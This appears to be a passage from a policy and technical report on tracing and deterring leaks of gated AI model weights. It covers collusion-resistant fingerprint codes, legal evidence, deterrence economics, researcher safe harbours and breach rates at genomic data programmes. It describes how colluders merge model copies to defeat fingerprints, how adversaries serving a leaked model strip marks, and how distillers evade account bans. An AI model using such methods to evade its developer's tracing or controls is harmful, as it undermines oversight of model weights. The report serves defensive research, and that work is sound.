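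This also happens outside toy examples. *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026) found that blending several users' marked copies of a recording can produce the mark of a user who wasn't involved. A distributor that rejects doubtful readings will accuse fewer innocent people.

### Codes that withstand collusion

Computer scientists studied this problem for software, music and film before anyone needed to trace AI models. In the 1990s, Boneh and Shaw's *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data* presented codes that let a distributor identify at least one member of a group that has compared copies. The codes assume that colluders can change a mark only where their copies differ. If every colluder's copy has a 1 in some position, the leaked copy will too. With enough positions, the distributor can use these shared values to identify a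 colluder.

The drawback was length. The number of positions in Boneh and Shaw's code grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of colluders. Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, reduced this to the square, and proved that no code can do better except by a constant factor. Skoric, Katzenbeisser and Celik (2007) then shortened Tardos's code about tenfold. For n recipients, up to c colluders and a chance η of accusing an innocent person, they proved that a code of about this length is enough:

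π² × c² × ln(n/η)

For 1,000 recipients and a one in a million chance of a false accusation, the formula gives these lengths:

| Colluders | Positions needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 820 |
| 3 | 1,840 |
| 5 | 5,110 |
| 10 | 20,450 |

The number of recipients matters much less. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 recipients lengthens the two-colluder code by only 11%.

Tardos's method makes some values rarer than others. For each position, the developer secretly picks a probability and gives each recipient a 1 with that probability. When a leaked copy appears, the developer gives every recipient a suspicion score. Sharing a rare value with the leaked copy raises the score a lot, sharing a common value raises it a little, and a mismatch lowers it.

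Suppose the developer gave each recipient a 10% chance of a 1 in some position, and the leaked copy has a 1 there. In the version of the scoring rule that AI researchers have used, each recipient with a 1 gains 3 points and each recipient with a 0 loses a third of a point. An innocent recipient's expected change is zero, since 0.1 × 3 equals 0.9 × ⅓. After 820 positions, an innocent recipient's score will usually be within about 30 points of zero. The colluders' combined score keeps rising, because every value in the leaked copy came from one of them.

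Merging two people's copies of a model can break the assumption behind these codes, because the merged model may answer a secret prompt in a way that neither original did. In *BlackCATT*, Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026) simulated mergers while they inserted the marks, and trained the copies so that a merged model would still give the same answer as one of the originals. They used small image classifiers that 20 participants had trained together, with 250 secret images in place of prompts. Their method identified a culprit in every trial with two colluders. With five, it missed the culprits 54% of the time on one classifier and never on the other. When they inserted the same kind of code without simulating mergers, it could identify a lone leaker but not a pair.

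The mathematical limit on false accusations assumes that the test images are independent of their assigned answers, which training can undermine. In their results, the method accused particular innocent participants too often to ignore under one alternative setting. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues also point out that one person can pose as two participants to get two copies. Careful identity checks therefore help with tracing as well as with deciding whom to admit.

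Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, tried to make collusion pointless instead. They gave each copy of an image generator a 48-bit mark that appears invisibly in every picture it makes. Without collusion, they could pick out the right copy among 10,000 almost every time. After two recipients merged their copies, the mark matched each of them on only about 75% of bits, as one would expect by chance. Two random codes agree on half their bits, which survive the merge, and the merged mark keeps each colluder's version of about half of the rest. The same happened with four earlier schemes, and the developer could confirm a colluder's involvement only 41% to 53% of the time.

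Fei and colleagues could not prevent this loss, so they rearranged the internals of each copy differently. Each copy works normally alone, but a merged one makes bad pictures. Merged copies' scores worsened from about 24 to 80 on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better. This protects the developer only if the colluders can't undo the rearrangement.

### How many marks fit, and what they cost

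A collusion-resistant code is of little use unless a model can carry enough marks. Until recently, language models could hold at most a few hundred marks, each a secret prompt and its answer, before their performance suffered. In 2025, a scheme called Perinucleus fit 24,576 into the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 without measurably harming it. If each mark reliably stored one bit, that would be enough for a code that protects 1,000 copies against ten colluders. In practice, a developer would need a larger margin, because some marks will fail and merged models may give unexpected answers.

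Most schemes for marking copies require a separate training run for each recipient, which is a heavy burden when there are hundreds. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second network to write the marks. The developer describes a secret prompt and the recipient's identifier in words, and the network produces the necessary changes to the weights in one step. In tests on 15 models with up to 7 billion weights, between 96% and 100% of the marks worked. A mark counted as working if it moved the model's answer significantly closer to the intended one, which is a lower standard than returning the identifier exactly.

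The effect on performance was less clear. The average score on three benchmarks rose for 13 of the 15 models, mainly because of large gains in reading comprehension that probably came from other training material. On a test of general knowledge, scores fell for 14 of the 15 models, by up to 5.5 percentage points. Recipients doing research might object to a difference that large, particularly if it varied from copy to copy and made their results harder to compare.

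Fingerprinting can also damage a model's writing with little effect on its benchmark scores. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) confines the green-token signal to one kind of text, such as French, so that the model behaves normally elsewhere. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (Hwang, Nasery and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with Llama 3.1. The marked model's accuracy on French tests fell only from 64% to 61%, but an AI judge's score for its French stories fell from 7.76 to 3.73.

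Hwang and colleagues reduced the damage by favouring green tokens only where the model gave its top choices nearly equal probability. The resulting signal is too sparse to detect in a short text, but a developer testing a suspect model can pool hundreds of answers.

### How many marks survive

People who obtain a model often alter it for ordinary reasons, for example by compressing it to fit on a cheaper computer. Survival rates vary widely between schemes:

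| Type of mark | What happened to the model | How much survived |
|---|---|---|
| Secret prompts written by a second network | Compression to 8 bits per weight | 94–100% of marks |
| Secret prompts, two earlier schemes | Fine-tuning on French conversations | 0–40% of marks |
| Green-token signal in French | The same fine-tuning | 100% of marks |
| 48-bit mark in an image generator | 10,000 steps of fine-tuning | Over 90% of bits |

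Chen and colleagues also report that nearly all their marks survived fine-tuning on two other datasets, so whether a mark survives depends on the fine-tuning data as well as the scheme.

Marks are much less reliable against someone trying to defeat them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten schemes against an attacker who runs a leaked model as an online service, knows how the fingerprinting scheme works, and wants to keep the model useful to customers. Eight of the schemes, including Perinucleus, failed every check. Another failed 94% of checks, and the best, which uses a statistical signal, failed 65%. All ten were ownership schemes, but a recipient code built from the same kinds of marks would have the same weaknesses.

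These failure rates apply when the developer can only send the suspect model questions. In the leaks of Stable Diffusion, LLaMA and the watermarked miqu, somebody posted the model publicly, so the developer could download the file and look for marks in the weights. A hobbyist who shares a file within hours of receiving it may not have altered it. Tracing is therefore most promising for impulsive public leaks, and much less so when a skilled company quietly obtains the weights and offers the model under another name.

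### Logs and accounts for hosted models

A developer that hosts its model doesn't need to mark the weights, because it can record which account sent each query, when, and from what network address and device. A mark in a downloaded copy is useful only after the copy has surfaced, but the developer of a hosted model can investigate while the leak is still going on if an approved account is active in two distant cities at once or suddenly starts sending queries day and night.

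Logs are most informative when each person has a separate login. If 60 analysts at a bank share one access key, the developer can trace a leak to the bank but not to an individual analyst. Requiring a physical security key for each user would narrow the search further and make it harder for a recipient who lent out a login to claim that someone stole the password. Even then, outsiders who get in through a contractor, as the Mythos group did, may look like the contractor's own staff in the logs.

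Account logs record little about what happens to a model's answers after a recipient gets them. If those answers turn up in a competitor's training data, the developer could search its logs for the same text. It could also give each account its own green-token watermark key, much as Genius hid a pattern of apostrophes in its lyrics. Both methods work only if enough of the original wording remains.

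### What a match proves in court

No court appears to have ruled on a recipient fingerprint in an AI model. The Beijing court in the Douyin case compared two companies' model parameters, but only to decide whether one had copied from the other. A developer relying on a recipient fingerprint would have to prove that the method works, that its delivery records are accurate, and that the defendant is responsible for the leak.

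To decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough to present to a jury, a US federal judge considers whether it has been tested, how often it is wrong and whether other experts accept it. The developer should calculate the error rate for its whole list of recipients. Fei and colleagues required at least 41 bits to match in the 48-bit mark for image generators. Random bits would match a given recipient's mark that closely about once in 3.2 million tries, but the chance that they would match at least one of 10,000 recipients is about 0.3%. This is still strong evidence, though a defendant could fairly ask whether the calculation accounts for collusion.

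The defendant could also blame the developer, which created all the marks and may have kept every marked copy. One of its employees could have leaked a recipient's version, or the developer could have inserted the mark after the leak. *ZK-Trace* (2026) addresses this with a registry of cryptographic commitments, which fix each participant's mark in advance without revealing it. In tests on models that detect interference with satellite navigation, the method identified the leaker in all ten runs, and the registry confirmed the accusation each time without the suspect's cooperation. A developer could get some of the same protection more simply by depositing its records with an independent party before delivery and deleting its own marked copies.

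If the developer reveals a secret prompt in open court to prove a match, anyone else running the leaked model can block that prompt, and it may no longer work as evidence against them. The developer can ask the judge to seal the details, and it should keep other secret prompts in reserve.

Even a perfect match shows only which copy leaked. The recipient may have posted it, or a hacker, a contractor or a colleague with access to the same computer may have taken it. In the film piracy case *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a film company could not sue a man just because someone had pirated its film over an internet connection registered in his name. He ran an adult care home, where other people could use the connection. A developer with only a fingerprint match would have the same difficulty showing that a particular researcher leaked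 a model.

In a civil case, the developer only has to show that its account is more likely true than not. A match could justify asking the court for the recipient's access logs and messages, which might show who copied the file. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person copied the file with the intent the law requires.

The contract can make it less important who was to blame for a leak. If a university has accepted security and reporting duties, the developer can sue it for breaching them even if a thief took the file. An agreement could also make the recipient pay for any leak of its copy, whatever the cause. Matching the leaked file to that copy would then prove most of the developer's case, but many careful institutions would refuse to accept liability for a theft they could not have prevented.

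## Whether fear of legal consequences reduces leaks

A fingerprint helps a developer find a leaker, but it prevents a leak only if the recipient thinks about getting caught before acting. Economists and criminologists have studied how the risk of getting caught affects behavior for decades, mainly among offenders, employees and people who share music online. Nobody appears to have published a study of people who receive gated AI models, so research on these other groups is the best available guide.

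### Becker's model

Economists usually start from Gary Becker's model of crime, first published in 1968 (*Crime and Punishment*, Becker 1974). In this model, people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. Criminals differ from other people in the costs and benefits they face, so the model doesn't need to assume they have a special psychology.

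Call the chance of punishment c (its certainty) and the size of the punishment s (its severity), with s expressed in money. Let Y be the offender's income from the offence, which includes non-financial rewards such as excitement or revenge, and let U be the satisfaction the offender gets from a given amount. The offence is then worth

c × U(Y − s) + (1 − c) × U(Y)

The formula simplifies to Y − cs for someone who is neutral about risk, meaning they mind a 1% chance of losing $100 as much as a certain loss of $1. If such a recipient would otherwise gain nothing, they leak the model when the benefit, Y, is greater than cs, the chance of punishment multiplied by its size.

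Suppose a developer gives a model to 1,000 recipients under a contract that sets damages of $1 million for a leak. If every copy is identical, the developer might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of identifying the leaker, so the expected cost of leaking is only $1,000. A fingerprint that raised the chance to 50% would raise the expected cost to $500,000. But a leaker who owns only $50,000 can't lose more than that, so their expected cost would be $25,000.

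| | Leaker can pay $1 million | Leaker owns $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies, 1 in 1,000 chance of punishment | $1,000 | $50 |
| Fingerprinted copies, 50% chance of punishment | $500,000 | $25,000 |

The fingerprint multiplies the expected cost of a leak by 500 for both leakers. Raising the damages to $10 million instead would increase the richer leaker's expected cost, up to the limit of what they own, but would not change the poorer leaker's.

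The 50% in this example is the chance that the developer notices the leak, traces the copy, identifies who was responsible, decides to sue, wins and collects. If it identified half of all leakers, sued a fifth of those and won half its cases, the chance of punishment would be 5% and the expected cost $50,000. No developer is publicly known to have sued anyone over Stable Diffusion, LLaMA, miqu or Claude Mythos Preview, so a recipient who knew this might assume an even lower chance.

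A risk-neutral offender considers only the chance of being punished multiplied by the size of the penalty. A 1 in 1,000 chance of paying $500 million should deter them as much as a 50% chance of paying $1 million. Becker points out that catching offenders costs money, so the cheapest policy against such people would combine a tiny chance of conviction with an enormous penalty. A developer that sends everyone identical files under a contract with severe penalties is in effect following this policy, since identical files make a leak hard to trace. But hardly any recipient could pay $500 million, and people seem to respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the size of the penalty.

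### Leakers who cannot pay

People are judgment-proof if they cannot pay the damages a court would order. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. They will therefore spend too little on preventing accidents and take on risky activities they would avoid if they had to bear the full cost.

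This model is about accidents, so it fits a recipient who loses the weights through poor security. Suppose a laboratory has $1 million, and a leak would do $10 million of harm. There is a 2% chance that someone will steal the weights, and a $15,000 secure server would halve it. The server is well worth buying, because it would prevent $100,000 of expected harm. But the laboratory can never pay more than $1 million, so the server would reduce its expected payment by only $10,000, from $20,000 to $10,000. The laboratory will not buy the server, because that saving is less than the server's price.

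The outcome changes under a negligence rule, which makes the laboratory liable only if it fails to take proper precautions. Buying the server still costs $15,000, but it now saves the laboratory $20,000 by removing its liability completely. Shavell proved that people whose assets fall somewhat short of the harm they could cause may take proper care under a negligence rule when they would not under strict liability, which makes them pay for every accident. A developer may therefore get better security from a contract that names specific precautions than from a seemingly tougher one that makes the recipient pay for any leak.

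A negligence rule cannot help if the recipient has too little to lose. If the laboratory had only $500,000, buying the server would reduce the damages it expects to pay by $10,000. That is less than the server costs, so the laboratory would again do without it. Some gated models could also cause more harm than any recipient could pay for, and a contract with the developer would not cover most of that harm.

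A developer could adopt some of the remedies Shavell considers, such as requiring recipients to carry insurance. Insurance restores the incentive to be careful if the insurer can inspect a laboratory's security, because it will then charge careless laboratories more. Otherwise insurance weakens that incentive further, because the laboratory no longer risks even its own money. A developer could also refuse recipients with few assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can exclude people who ought to take part, and here they would keep out many independent researchers.

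Making an employer liable for its staff works better if the employer has money and can control what its staff do, which is one reason to get a university's signature as well as a student's. Governments can also threaten prison, which does not depend on the offender's wealth. Shavell notes that imprisonment is also expensive for society.

Some leakers escape payment because nobody finds them. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call this the "disappearing defendant" problem and distinguish it from the judgment-proof problem, in which the defendant cannot pay. The anonymous person who posted LLaMA on 4chan is a disappearing defendant, regardless of wealth. Fingerprints help only with the first problem, and insurance and institutional signatures help only with the second. In the example of the $1 million penalty, the poorer leaker's expected cost is $25,000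 with a fingerprint alone. The expected cost of a leak is $1,000 with a solvent guarantor alone and $500,000 with both, although the guarantor would pay most of that and would have to find a way to deter the leaker.

### Certainty against severity

Criminologists have tested whether people respond more to the chance of punishment or to its size. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, finds far more support for certainty, and in particular for the certainty of getting caught, as distinct from what happens afterwards. Many older studies could not tell whether punishment was affecting crime or crime was affecting punishment. Nagin relies on five that largely avoid this problem:

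| Threat | How researchers tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A short jail term for not paying a court fine | Randomised trial | Many more people paid |
| 25 years or more for a third serious offence in California | Compared people with two such convictions to people tried twice but convicted once | About 20% fewer arrests |
| Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia | Compared adults with juveniles, and Richmond with similar cities | No apparent effect |
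| Adult courts from age 18 in Florida | Looked for a sudden drop in offending at 18 | Tiny drop, easily explained by chance |
| Adult courts at the age of majority across the US | Surveyed young men about their expectations and offences | Expected risk of jail for car theft rose 5.2 percentage points, with no convincing change in behaviour |

The people in the fine-payment trial faced a mild punishment that was imminent and almost certain, while the Californians faced an extreme one. Nagin notes that the cost of the extra imprisonment in California probably far exceeded the benefit of the resulting reduction in crime. Nagin infers that introducing a modest punishment can change behaviour a lot, but making an already long sentence longer does little. If recipients respond in the same way, a developer would gain little by raising damages from $1 million to $10 million.

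This result is consistent with Becker's model, in which people who enjoy risk respond more to a change in the certainty of punishment than to an equal percentage change in its severity. Nagin suggests another explanation, which may fit scientists and engineers better. People who are arrested can lose friends, a job and their reputation, whatever sentence follows. These losses depend mainly on getting caught, so they make certainty matter more.

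An approved recipient may have a great deal to lose even if the developer does not sue. A researcher whose university learned that they had leaked a model might never be given another. But the developer has to tell somebody about the leak for this to happen. Mistral did not publicly name the customer or the employee behind the miqu leak, so other customers could not see what consequences, if any, they faced.

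Studies of office workers are more relevant to gated AI models than studies of street crime. *A meta-analysis of deterrence theory in information security policy compliance research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) combined 35 studies, with 10,547 responses in total, on whether employees follow their employer's security rules. The table shows the average correlation between employees' beliefs about punishment and their compliance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Formal punishments come from the employer, and informal ones include losing colleagues' respect.

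| Belief about punishment | Correlation with following the rules | Sets of results |
|---|---|---|
| Formal punishment is likely | 0.33 | 33 |
| Formal punishment is severe | 0.29 | 28 |
| Informal punishment is likely | 0.31 | 4 |
| Informal punishment is severe | 0.23 | 4 |
| Punishment is quick | 0.22 | 4 |

These effects are small to medium. A correlation of 0.33 means that beliefs about the certainty of punishment account for about 11% of the variation in employees' compliance, so most of the variation comes from other factors. Certainty has a slightly stronger correlation with compliance than severity does, but the margins of error overlap and the difference could be due to chance.

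The severity of punishment mattered more in studies of deliberate wrongdoing such as unauthorised access, where its correlation was 0.40, than in studies of lapses such as failing to log out, where it was 0.24. This suggests that a stiff penalty has some effect on people who are deciding whether to break a rule, and less on people who are not thinking about the rule.

All of these figures probably overstate the effect of deterrence. Most of the studies asked employees what they had done or would do, and people may not admit that they would break a rule. Conscientious employees may also assume that employers punish offenders, without that belief making them conscientious.

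### Contracts that change behaviour without a court

Courts may refuse to enforce some terms in gating contracts, but a recipient who does not know this may obey them anyway. The best evidence comes from noncompete clauses, which forbid employees to leave for a competitor. Some US states, notably California, do not enforce them.

Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2018), in *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility*, analysed a survey of 11,505 American workers, roughly one in five of whom had a noncompete at the time. About 40% said a noncompete had been a factor in turning down an offer from a competitor. Workers' beliefs about enforcement affected whether they saw the clause as a barrier, but whether the state's courts would actually enforce it did not. Workers who expected their employer to sue and win were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to turn down an offer because of the clause.

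Much of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether the employer had reminded the worker about the clause. A reminder was associated with a 39-point increase. The published version, *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), reports that workers with noncompetes were less likely to move, and more likely to move to a non-competitor when they did, whether or not their state enforces the clauses.

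Correcting workers' beliefs about whether a noncompete clause is enforceable only partly removes its deterrent effect. In *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, Prescott and Starr (2024) told some workers whether their clause was enforceable. The information changed what workers believed and what they said they would do, but some still treated an unenforceable clause as a reason to refuse a job.

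A developer could apply this cheaply by reminding recipients every few months of what they agreed to and telling them that their copy carries a fingerprint. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because an employer will almost certainly find out if a former worker joins a competitor, while a leaker can hope that nobody ever finds out. The survey also cannot show that reminders caused workers to stay, because employers may send reminders mainly to people who are likely to leave.

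An experiment avoids that last difficulty and measures leaks directly. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) worked with two finance firms that made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters, and randomly varied whether the contract contained a noncompete. Removing the noncompete increased movement between the competing firms by 36% to 52% but caused no detectable increase in leaked secrets. The experiment was large enough to rule out even small effects on leaks.

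Every contract in the experiment, with or without a noncompete, included a promise not to disclose confidential information. The experiment therefore shows that adding a noncompete gave no further protection, but not whether the confidentiality promise had any effect. The freelancers may have kept that promise, or they may have had little worth leaking. Cowgill and colleagues also found that many workers seemed unaware of their noncompete until the firms wrote to them after the job ended. People cannot be deterred by a clause they haven't noticed, which is a problem for any gated model whose recipients click "accept" without reading the terms.

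### Music sharers who stopped and files that stayed

The record industry's campaign against file sharing is the closest large-scale test of legal threats against people who copy digital files. In June 2003, the Recording Industry Association of America announced it would sue individuals who shared music online, and that September it sued 261 of them. By the end of 2008, it had sued or threatened about 35,000 people.

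In a 2006 study, Sudip Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked how many music files more than 2,000 users of a file-sharing network each made available early in the campaign, as the industry issued threats and filed suits. Sharing fell, and people who shared many files reacted differently from those who shared few. After the drop, the network still offered a substantial supply of music.

Sweden provided a cleaner test of whether a higher chance of getting caught deters people. In April 2009, a new law let copyright owners ask a court to make internet providers identify the customers behind particular IP addresses. This made copyright infringers easier to catch without changing what was illegal. In 2014, Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which had no such reform at the time. They estimated that the law reduced internet traffic by 16% and increased music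 sales by 36% in its first six months. These effects then almost disappeared, probably because copyright owners rarely used the law.

People therefore respond when they think they are more likely to get caught, but they stop responding if no consequences follow. A developer that sends stern letters and never acts on them should expect the same. Very large penalties are no substitute for enforcement. In 2009, a Minnesota jury ordered Jammie Thomas-Rasset to pay $1.92 million for sharing 24 songs. Courts later cut the award to $222,000, which she said she still could not pay.

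The record industry succeeded if fewer people shared music and more people bought it. Containing a dangerous model is much harder because a downloader needs only one copy. If 10,000 people are sharing leaked weights and a legal threat persuades 90% of them to stop, 1,000 copies are still available. Downloads may be slower and links harder to find, which could discourage casual users for a while but would do little to stop a determined criminal.

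Legal threats are more useful before the first copy gets out, if few enough people receive the model that a leak isn't almost certain anyway. They are also more useful for hosted models. If fear of losing an account halves the number of people who lend out their logins, the developer has half as many leaks to find and close.

### What moves different recipients

A university has reason to fear a legal penalty because it has money and a reputation to lose and a strong interest in receiving the next model. Its legal office will read a negotiated contract and may restrict who can use the weights. But a student who could post the file may own almost nothing, expect to leave within a year and never have seen the agreement. The threat is also weaker against some public universities in the US, because they usually share their state's broad immunity from damages suits in federal court. Concern for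 professional standing may be a stronger deterrent than the law. The Stanford researchers who built Alpaca held back its weights while they talked to Meta, although thousands of other people already had LLaMA.

The threat of losing future access is particularly effective against a university. Suppose a laboratory values its access to a developer's models at $200,000 a year and expects to keep it for five years. Exclusion would cost it $1 million, the same as the penalty in the earlier example. The developer can exclude the laboratory without going to court, and the threat works even if the laboratory has no savings. It does not work on someone who never expects to apply again, and it weakens as similar models become free to download. A developer may also exclude a laboratory on evidence that would not satisfy a court, so recipients need some way to appeal.

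A company with a reputation has similar reasons to behave well, and it might also lose customers if it mishandled a supplier's secrets. It can usually pay a substantial judgment, and it can monitor and dismiss its staff, so contract liability gives it a reason to control access. But in the miqu leak, an employee of one of Mistral's customers posted the model, even though the company presumably wanted to remain a customer. A developer therefore needs to know whether the company has made clear to the people who can copy the file that they would face consequences for leaking it.

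Money has much less influence on an employee who leaks on principle, because in Becker's terms the release is the reward. Alexandra Elbakyan, who founded the pirate library Sci-Hub because she believes scientific papers should be free, lives outside the reach of US courts and kept the site running after they awarded publishers nearly $20 million in 2017. She paused most new uploads during a later lawsuit in India, which she hoped to win, so even a committed campaigner may respond to a court she thinks will listen. An employee who believes that everyone should have a model might likewise respond to argument or to a legitimate way of raising the issue. A developer should also limit how many people can copy the weights by acting alone, because this safeguard does not depend on anyone's motives.

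Larger penalties for leaks may not deter careless contractors, because someone who leaves an access key in a public code repository isn't weighing benefits against penalties. The developer does better to penalise carelessness before it causes harm, for example by checking contractors' storage and suspending those who fail. Detection can then be almost certain, and the punishment can be as mild as a week without access. The fine-payment trial suggests that this combination works. Automatic measures, such as keys that expire after a day, help even if the contractor remains careless.

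Foreign competitors are the hardest to deter. They can gain months of progress from another developer's model and have little to fear from a contract, especially where local courts will not enforce an American judgment. They also have no official access to lose. When Anthropic closed one pool of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba moved to another.

Sanctions make punishment more severe for such companies, but how certain it is depends on whether developers can identify them. An article in Just Security points out that developers could identify them more easily by sharing details of fraudulent account networks. They share little because they are unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to tell each other. The article calls on US regulators to confirm that narrow exchanges are legal, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014. This would raise the chance of catching distillers without any new penalty.

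A foreign competitor that wants a gated model may instead pay an insider. The developer then has to deter the insider, who may have a house and a career in a country where prosecutors can reach them. Linwei Ding's sentence of just under a year shows that an insider can go to prison, though probably not for long. If the bribe is large, a good chance of being caught would deter an insider more than a few extra months in prison.

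### Silencing honest researchers

Legal threats also affect people who don't intend to leak anything. Independent researchers test whether models give dangerous advice, reveal private data or treat some groups unfairly. These tests often require them to provoke behaviour that the terms of use forbid.

These researchers are easier to punish than leakers. In the earlier example, an anonymous leaker with an unmarked copy faced an expected cost of $1,000. A researcher publishes a flaw under their own name, so the developer knows whom to sue. Even with only a 1% chance of being sued, the researcher faces an expected cost of $10,000 from the same $1 million penalty. The same contract can therefore deter the researcher ten times as strongly as the leaker, and the researcher may have nothing to gain but a publication.

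Legal threats can deter leaks even if nobody is sued. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket (2026)*, an American law review note, argues that confidentiality agreements discourage workers from voicing concerns even if employers never enforce them. An unenforceable noncompete is useful to an employer for the same reason. But a developer cannot easily deter leaks without also deterring legitimate work, because a researcher who overestimates the risk of a lawsuit will give up that work as readily as a recipient will give up a leak.

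Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and interviewed researchers. They found that developers' enforcement systems could suspend safety testers' accounts, and that few developers had adequate appeals processes. Some developers promised not to pursue researchers who reported flaws responsibly, but Harrington and Vermeulen thought these promises might be too weak to remove the fear of legal action. Special access programmes did not solve the problem, because developers chose who took part and could favour research that suited their priorities or posed less of a commercial threat.

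The proposed remedy is a comprehensive safe harbour, a binding promise to protect people who follow certain rules. Under the best-known proposal, which Shayne Longpre and colleagues published in 2024, developers would promise not to sue over good-faith safety research if the researcher follows accepted practice for disclosing flaws. They would also promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such research, and could let universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies or hear appeals.

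The case for this rests partly on computer security, where outsiders find many of the flaws that companies miss. In 2022, the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring computer misuse charges over good-faith security research, but developers can still sue for breach of contract or close a researcher's account. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined a related request to exempt AI safety researchers from the ban on bypassing digital locks, partly because it thought their difficulties came mainly from developers' control over their own platforms. If that is right, developers are best placed to remove those difficulties.

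Developers have responded mostly through their policies. According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of their proposal, though the researchers still found its scope unclear. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires approval in advance. Neither policy is the general promise that the researchers wanted.

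There is a reasonable argument for approving evaluators in advance. A developer cannot tell from a request for a working cyberattack alone whether it came from an evaluator or a criminal, and a criminal can easily claim good faith afterwards. Anthropic found that fraudsters were exploiting its security research programmes to get accounts for distillation. If a safe harbour prevented suspensions, a distiller could call itself a safety laboratory and keep collecting answers while the developer investigated.

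This argument supports checking who researchers are, but it does not support letting a developer choose which research they may do or sue them for publishing an embarrassing result. An independent body could verify identities, and a developer could still pause an account that was sending millions of queries, as long as it reviewed the case quickly.

A safe harbour also need not weaken protection against leaks. Evaluators can test a model without giving anyone its weights, sharing a login or training a competing model on its answers, so a safe harbour can exclude all three. Extraction research is an exception, because showing that an attack works may mean recovering part of a hidden model. A safe harbour could require researchers to delete what they recover and withhold sensitive details, as Carlini and colleagues did, but without requiring the developer's permission. Otherwise a developer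 could block the research by refusing.

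## How often recipients break the rules in comparable programmes

The known leaks of gated AI models are too few to estimate a leak rate. But some older programmes have shared sensitive, easily copied material with vetted recipients for a decade or more, and several have kept count of incidents.

### Genetic data at the NIH

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs dbGaP, a database that links people's genes to their health and other traits. To get restricted data, a scientist describes the planned research, and a committee checks that it fits what the participants consented to. The scientist and their institution agree to use the data only for that research, keep them secure, share them only with approved people and report any breach within 24 hours. Recipients have usually downloaded the files to their own machines.

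More than 2,200 investigators had used the database by the end of 2013, Dina Paltoo and colleagues reported in 2014. NIH's *Genomic Data Sharing* gives a slightly later count of 27 reported violations in nearly 21,000 approved requests from over 3,300 investigators. NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* lists 38 violations in 42,292 approved requests, or 0.1%, by July 2018.

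Few of those violations were leaks. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) describes every case. In 20 of the 38, NIH or the researchers who had supplied the data made the mistake. For example, a software bug recorded a refusal as an approval. In most of the other 18, recipients either did research they hadn't described or released results too early.

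Only three recipients gave restricted data to outsiders. One uploaded them to a sharing site, where three unapproved people downloaded them. Another posted information about participants on a public website, and a third sent data to a journal that wanted them for peer review. These three cases amount to one per 14,000 approved requests. At the time of the earlier count, the average investigator had made about six requests. If that average held, roughly one investigator in 2,200 (just under 0.05%) gave data to outsiders over eleven years.

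NIH suspended recipients in 14 cases, for between one and six months. The penalties did not always match the risk to participants. Three researchers who published or presented results too early each lost access for six months, while the one who posted participants' information publicly lost it for three months. NIH also recalled a dataset after learning that it included 77 people who had not consented to sharing, and confirmed that all 64 recipients who had downloaded the file had destroyed their copies. Those recipients had little reason to refuse, unlike someone who has sought out a leaked model.

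GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, lists 40 confirmed violations of the rules for NIH's databases between July 2018 and May 2024. Ten were failures to cite a database, but seven were security breaches, such as compromised servers, and in three cases unapproved people gained access to data. NIH imposed penalties in eight of the 40 cases, and often imposed none if researchers had reported the problem themselves and fixed it quickly.

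NIH learned of these violations from researchers' own reports, whistleblowers and its reviews of annual renewals. It did not routinely check whether recipients encrypted the data or locked their server rooms, so GAO warns that NIH may be missing violations. The volume of requests supports this concern. NIH received about 47,200 requests in the 2023 financial year and approved roughly 78% of them, nearly as many as dbGaP approved in its first eleven years, yet it confirmed only about seven violations a year. Recipients may have become more careful, or NIH may be detecting a smaller share of violations.

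NIH has since tightened its rules. In April 2024 it stopped approving new requests from China, Russia and four other countries, although none of the 40 violations involved those countries. Stricter security standards took effect in January 2025, and NIH has consulted on a broader policy for restricted data.

### UK Biobank

UK Biobank holds genetic and health data on 500,000 British volunteers, with names and addresses removed, and has shared the data with researchers worldwide since 2012. Every institution signs the same non-negotiable three-year agreement. It forbids passing the data to anyone unauthorised, requires deletion when the project ends and allows UK Biobank to conduct audits.

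The first known problem was carelessness. Journals often ask scientists to publish their computer code, and some posted UK Biobank participants' data along with it. UK Biobank first found data on a code-sharing site in 2022, according to a message from its chief executive (Collins, 2026). Between July and December 2025, it sent GitHub 80 legal notices asking for removals, according to The Next Web. One exposed dataset contained hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 participants, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026). UK Biobank suspended a major US university because one of its researchers had been careless.

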